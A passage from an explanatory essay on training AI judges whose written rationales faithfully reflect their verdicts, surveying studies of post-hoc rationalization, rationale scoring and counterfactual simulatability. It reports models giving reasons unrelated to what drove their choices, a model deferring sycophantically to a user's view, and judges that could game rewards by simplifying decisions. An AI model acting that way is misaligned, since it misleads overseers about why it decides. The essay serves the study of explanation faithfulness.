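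The judge is instructed to predict which response expert annotators will favour. This makes the task more objective still, because the prediction can be correct even when there is no fact about which text is better. A judge that takes the instructions literally might reason that experts tend to favour longer answers. That rationale would be faithful to how it made the prediction, but it would match none of the annotators' reasons, because they explained their choices by describing the texts and not their own habits.

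People's reasons are also expensive to collect, may not accurately explain their choices, and differ between groups. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* warns that one group's criticisms may not suit readers from another region or culture, and that its method may not work on fully open-ended tasks. Methods such as the one in *Judging the Justification* don't need human reasons because they check a rationale against the texts and the verdict. If a developer instead rewards the judge for matching human reasons on the humble-god pair, someone has to decide whether it should learn to sound like the four readers who chose A or the three who chose B.

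## What training rewards when it checks the link between reasons and verdict

Developers can reward judges for giving reasons that fit their own verdicts instead of for repeating people's reasons. Reasons can fit a verdict by supporting it, so that someone who accepts them has grounds for the same choice, or by having led the judge to it. Judges P and R both supported their choice of A by praising its imagery, but only P's verdict came from the imagery. Readers can check for support themselves, but finding out what produced a verdict takes experiments on the judge.

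### Reasons for an answer the model already had

The clearest cases of reasoning that supports an answer without having produced it come from models that see the answer before they start reasoning. Developers often have good answers to questions but no written reasoning, so they show a model the question and the answer and ask for reasoning that leads from one to the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning of this kind about requests that people had sent to chatbots.

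To measure how strongly the answer steered the reasoning, they compared the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

anchoring = average of [*H*(next word | question, text so far) − *H*(next word | question, answer, text so far)]

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Some anchoring is unavoidable, because even an honest argument is easier to predict when its conclusion is known. Comparisons between methods are therefore more informative than any single score.

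When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, it repeated slightly fewer of the answer's words, but anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Asking the model to first outline its steps without the answer's content brought anchoring down to 33.3. On average, GPT-5.4 rated this reasoning 4.1 for standing on its own as a derivation, but 4.2 for being driven by the answer when it could see the answer too.

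This matters for judges that learn from justifications written after the verdict, as in *GRAM-R²*. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answer-first reasoning, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The training data contained little mathematics, which probably explains much of the fall, since the best version of the outline method also lowered the score, to 44.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to a habit of arguing confidently towards a conclusion, which is of little help to a model that hasn't reached one yet.

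### Grading a rationale as an argument

*Judging the Justification* trains judges on the quality of their arguments, using a method called DECERT. A language model breaks each rationale into separate claims, and the method then gives the rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness measures whether the claims are true of the two responses and follow from one another. A chain of claims scores no higher than its weakest link.
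- Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the responses the rationale addresses. Another model lists up to six of these differences without seeing any rationale or verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the claims are enough to justify the verdict under a fixed list of weighted criteria.

Decision support counts any criterion the rationale leaves out as going against the verdict. Suppose the criteria are imagery, plot and pace, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rationale for story A shows only that A has the better imagery. Plot and pace could both favour B, so A's guaranteed lead is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. The score is (1 + lead)/2, which is 0.5. If the rationale adds that B has the better plot, the score stays the same, because plot was already counted for B. If it also shows that the pace is equal, the lead rises to 0.2 and the score to 0.6. Admitting a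 point against the verdict therefore doesn't lower the judge's score.

The overall quality of a rationale is

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

so a rationale that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall.

To create training data, the researchers collected eight judgments of each pair of responses from two existing models. They gave each judgment a total score:

total = (1(*v* = *ℓ*) + 0.5 × quality) / 1.5

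If only some of the eight verdicts matched the label, the researchers paired the judgments with the highest and lowest totals. If all eight matched, they paired the judgments with the best and worst rationales, provided the two rationales differed enough in quality. They then trained the judge to make the better judgment in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both verdicts matched the label, so a judge trained on verdicts alone could have learned nothing from them.

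One such pair concerned how long light takes to travel a certain distance. Response A correctly gave about 6.62 hours, while response B gave about 5 minutes. Both judgments picked A. The one that identified B's error had a quality of 0.98. The other, which called B's answer factually correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation, had a quality of 0.49.

Adding the same-verdict pairs to verdict-only training made an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge more accurate. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. When the researchers changed something important in a response, the judge also changed its assessment accordingly in 88.9% of its rationales, up from 64.5% before the pairs were added.

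All of this concerns whether the reasons support the verdict. If someone made A less vivid, Judge R could pass the editing test by replacing its praise for A's imagery with other praise, while still picking A for its length. DECERT would also give P and R the same score for the same words. If R admitted that it chose A for its length, it would get a low quality score, because length is not one of the criteria and does not show that A is better. The method therefore discourages such admissions, as rewards for matching human reasons do. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the rationales reflect how the judge actually decides.

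### A "correct" verdict on a matter of taste

In DECERT's training data, a verdict is correct if it matches a recorded human preference. Suppose the humble-god stories were in the data, labeled A because one more student chose A than B. Even the worst rationale for A would get a total of at least 1/1.5 = 0.67, while the best rationale for B would get only 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. So the judge would learn to prefer a careless case for A to an excellent case for B.

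The quality score is also hard to apply to stories. For general requests, the criteria are correctness and following instructions (30% each), completeness (25%) and clarity (15%). The depth of the god's character doesn't clearly belong under any of them. The list of important differences also records which response each difference favours. If it counts the fully drawn god in B's favour, a reader who thinks the god slows the story down gets no credit for that point. The lists also don't reliably match people's priorities. In a test on 500 annotated examples, the model that makes them found only about 29% of the issues in the reference lists.

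A developer could adapt the criteria to stories, but readers would disagree about how to weight them. The method could still check whether a rationale describes the stories accurately and argues consistently from a stated standard. This would be useful even when no verdict is objectively correct, as long as nobody takes a high score to mean that the judge followed that standard.

### Critiques that fit better when they come second

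In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against specific requirements. The judges gave a true-or-false verdict and a short critique, with the verdict first in some tests and the critique first in others. A larger model then audited whether each critique logically supported its verdict.

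In seven of eight comparisons, critiques supported the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict first. A critique written after the verdict can't have produced it, although it may accurately describe what did. These critiques probably fit better because the judge can see the verdict and write something to match, whereas a judge that writes its critique first may then give a verdict that departs from it. So a developer who selects judges only for how often their critiques support their verdicts could end up with judges that decide first and justify afterwards.

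The developer might also have a performance reason to put the verdict first. When Zhang and colleagues used the judges to train other models, judges that gave the verdict first produced the best results in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that a weak judge can mislead itself by writing an inaccurate critique first. Their judges were fairly small and the requirements were more definite than literary merit, so the best order for story judges may differ.

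### Training models to report weights that researchers chose

A developer needs to know what produced a choice to reward accurate reports of it. Plunkett and colleagues knew because they randomly assigned the weights each character used to choose, a set-up that Atkinson and colleagues later borrowed. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The models learned these preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between their revealed weights and the assigned ones.

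The researchers then trained the models to report the weights. For half of the characters, they asked how heavily the model was weighting each attribute and supplied the assigned weights as the correct answer. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. These are the correlations between stated and revealed weights:

| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
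|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Assigned preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Assigned preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, guessed poorly, so common sense can't explain the later accuracy. The final correlations are close to 0.80, which is the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of from studies of people reporting their own weights.

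This training rewards true reports even when they are implausible. If Macbeth favours low ceilings, saying so is correct, however odd it sounds.

The supplied answers described the models slightly inaccurately, because the models had learned the assigned weights imperfectly. Plunkett and colleagues accepted this so that the models could not improve merely by learning to report where they had departed from those weights. The training still brought the reports closer to how the models actually chose.

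The native preferences are the most relevant to ordinary judges, since nobody had trained them into the models. To test them, Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 new characters and asked, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. After training to report weights only for the original characters, the models became much better at reporting the weights behind these new choices. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the scale, such as giving a negative number to an attribute that counts against an option. The researchers leave open whether the models introspect.

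A developer can't supply the correct answers for an ordinary story judge, because nobody assigned its weights. The developer could train the judge on invented characters whose weights are assigned, and hope that it also gets better at explaining its verdicts on stories. But Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with five listed attributes, which is very different from comparing the deaths of two characters. The developer could also fit weights to the judge's own verdicts, as Cao and colleagues did, but those weights describe the judge's general tendencies, not its reason for a particular verdict.

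*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates which word in a text most influenced the model, then builds training explanations around that word. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful ones are unavailable.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to strengthen the link between reasons and verdict inside the model. They trained small models' internal representations of rationales to predict the result of an automatic check. In an experiment on code, these representations predicted the result correctly 98.6% of the time, but the model's written explanations described unrelated algorithms.

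### Rewarding rationales that predict verdicts on edited pairs

The most promising substitute is to test a rationale by what it predicts. A developer edits the stories, asks the judge for a new verdict, and checks whether someone who read the original rationale could have predicted it. For a judge, the reward would be

reward = 1(*g*(*x*, *e*, *v*, *x*′) = *v*′)

where *x* is the original pair, *e* the rationale and *v* the verdict. The edited pair is *x*′, the judge's verdict on it is *v*′, and *g* is the prediction of another model that has read the rationale. Suppose that the edit makes the imagery of the two stories equal, so that B has the better plot and A is longer:

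| Judge | Rationale for picking A | Predicted verdict | Actual verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | "A has the better imagery" | B | B | 1 |
| R | "A has the better imagery" | A is no longer ahead, so B | A | 0 |
| R | "A is longer" | A | A | 1 |

P and R now get different rewards for the same words, and R does better by telling the truth. This reward measures what researchers call simulatability, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes as a special case of faithfulness.

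Models' explanations have some of this property even without special training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best models helped another model correct roughly a third of the wrong predictions it had made without them. Some explanations were still badly misleading. One model explained its decision about whether a car should swerve, then did the opposite of what its explanation implied when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

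In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with a reward of this kind. They added cues to questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what it would answer without the cue. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to state the cue's influence correctly, then learned to prefer the new version. The training did not penalize the model for following a cue.

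The success score combined the share of influenced answers that the second model detected with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

One of their examples is close to a matter of taste. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model answered that it wasn't wrong because the offence was minor. After training, it gave the same answer and still deferred to the user, but readers could now see this because it wrote that it would otherwise have answered "yes" and added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

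The results were much weaker outside this setting. When a cue argued against an answer instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tried more varied edits, such as asking which item was least common instead of most common, but predictions improved by only about 2 points. Training on cues did not carry over to these edits. A story judge trained to admit that dates swayed it might therefore still not admit that length did.

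### Learning what would change one's own behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of influences. An AI investigator looked for surprising responses to real users' requests, then edited each request in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a tale of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

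The researchers trained two models on tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether particular edits would change their own responses. Both models improved on new requests, requests from a different source, and planted cues they had not trained on. On the new requests, they predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations.

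Training the models to explain themselves in prose was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to planted cues rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other requests, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently claimed that specific edits would have effects they often didn't have. This matters for story judges because a rationale is much more like a prose explanation than a yes-or-no answer.

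Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. A different model trained on the same data could predict its behaviour equally well. A judge trained this way might learn about itself much as an outsider would, which would make its rationales accurate without making them grounded. A developer could just as well train a second model to explain the judge.

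*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a reward that is closer to a cue test. A model would earn it by mentioning a factor when changing that factor flips its decision, and by omitting the factor otherwise. This would suit a judge like R, but it could wrongly penalize one like S, which had more than one sufficient reason, unless the reward also accounted for changes in confidence.

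*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to testing models' explanations with edits at all, because small changes to a prompt, or merely asking for an explanation, can alter the answer. This is another reason to compare each edit with trivial ones and to ask for each verdict many times. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a request. They counted an edit as effective if it changed a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points, and they excluded everything in between. They also tried to exclude unstable behaviour, such as a protagonist's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Such rules might exclude most of a story judge's close calls.

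### Judges that become easier to describe

A judge rewarded for predictability can raise its reward by describing its decisions better or by making decisions that are easier to describe. Suppose someone improves B's plot until A is 7 points behind on it. P's total falls to 6 − 7 = −1, so it switches to B. A predictor that has read only "A has the better imagery" would probably predict that P stays with A, and P would lose the reward. P could avoid this next time by mentioning the plot. It could also stop giving plot any weight, and its short rationale would then be enough to predict its verdicts.

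Hase and Potts may have found a mild version of this. On moral and legal questions, answers to their varied edits became easier to predict, even for a model that saw only the original answer and not the reasoning. The improvement therefore came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Accuracy usually changed by only a point or two, but a story judge has no comparable measure of accuracy. If its verdicts stopped depending on plot, its rationales would be faithful and its verdicts still defensible, and developers might not find out until the models it trained began to write badly plotted stories.

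One safeguard is to reward a rationale only for improving on the prediction someone could make from the verdict alone. Another is to keep the judge's behaviour fixed while it learns to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues tried this by penalizing a model for departing from its original responses to ordinary requests. The model's behaviour hardly changed, but its predictions about itself did not improve. The penalty also keeps the training data accurate, because the data describe how the model behaved before training.

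If a judge writes its reasons before its verdict, training that changes the reasons can change the verdict too. The verdict is easier to hold fixed when the judge gives it first and explains it in a later message. A developer may therefore have to choose between a rationale that helps produce the verdict and one that describes a verdict unchanged by the training.
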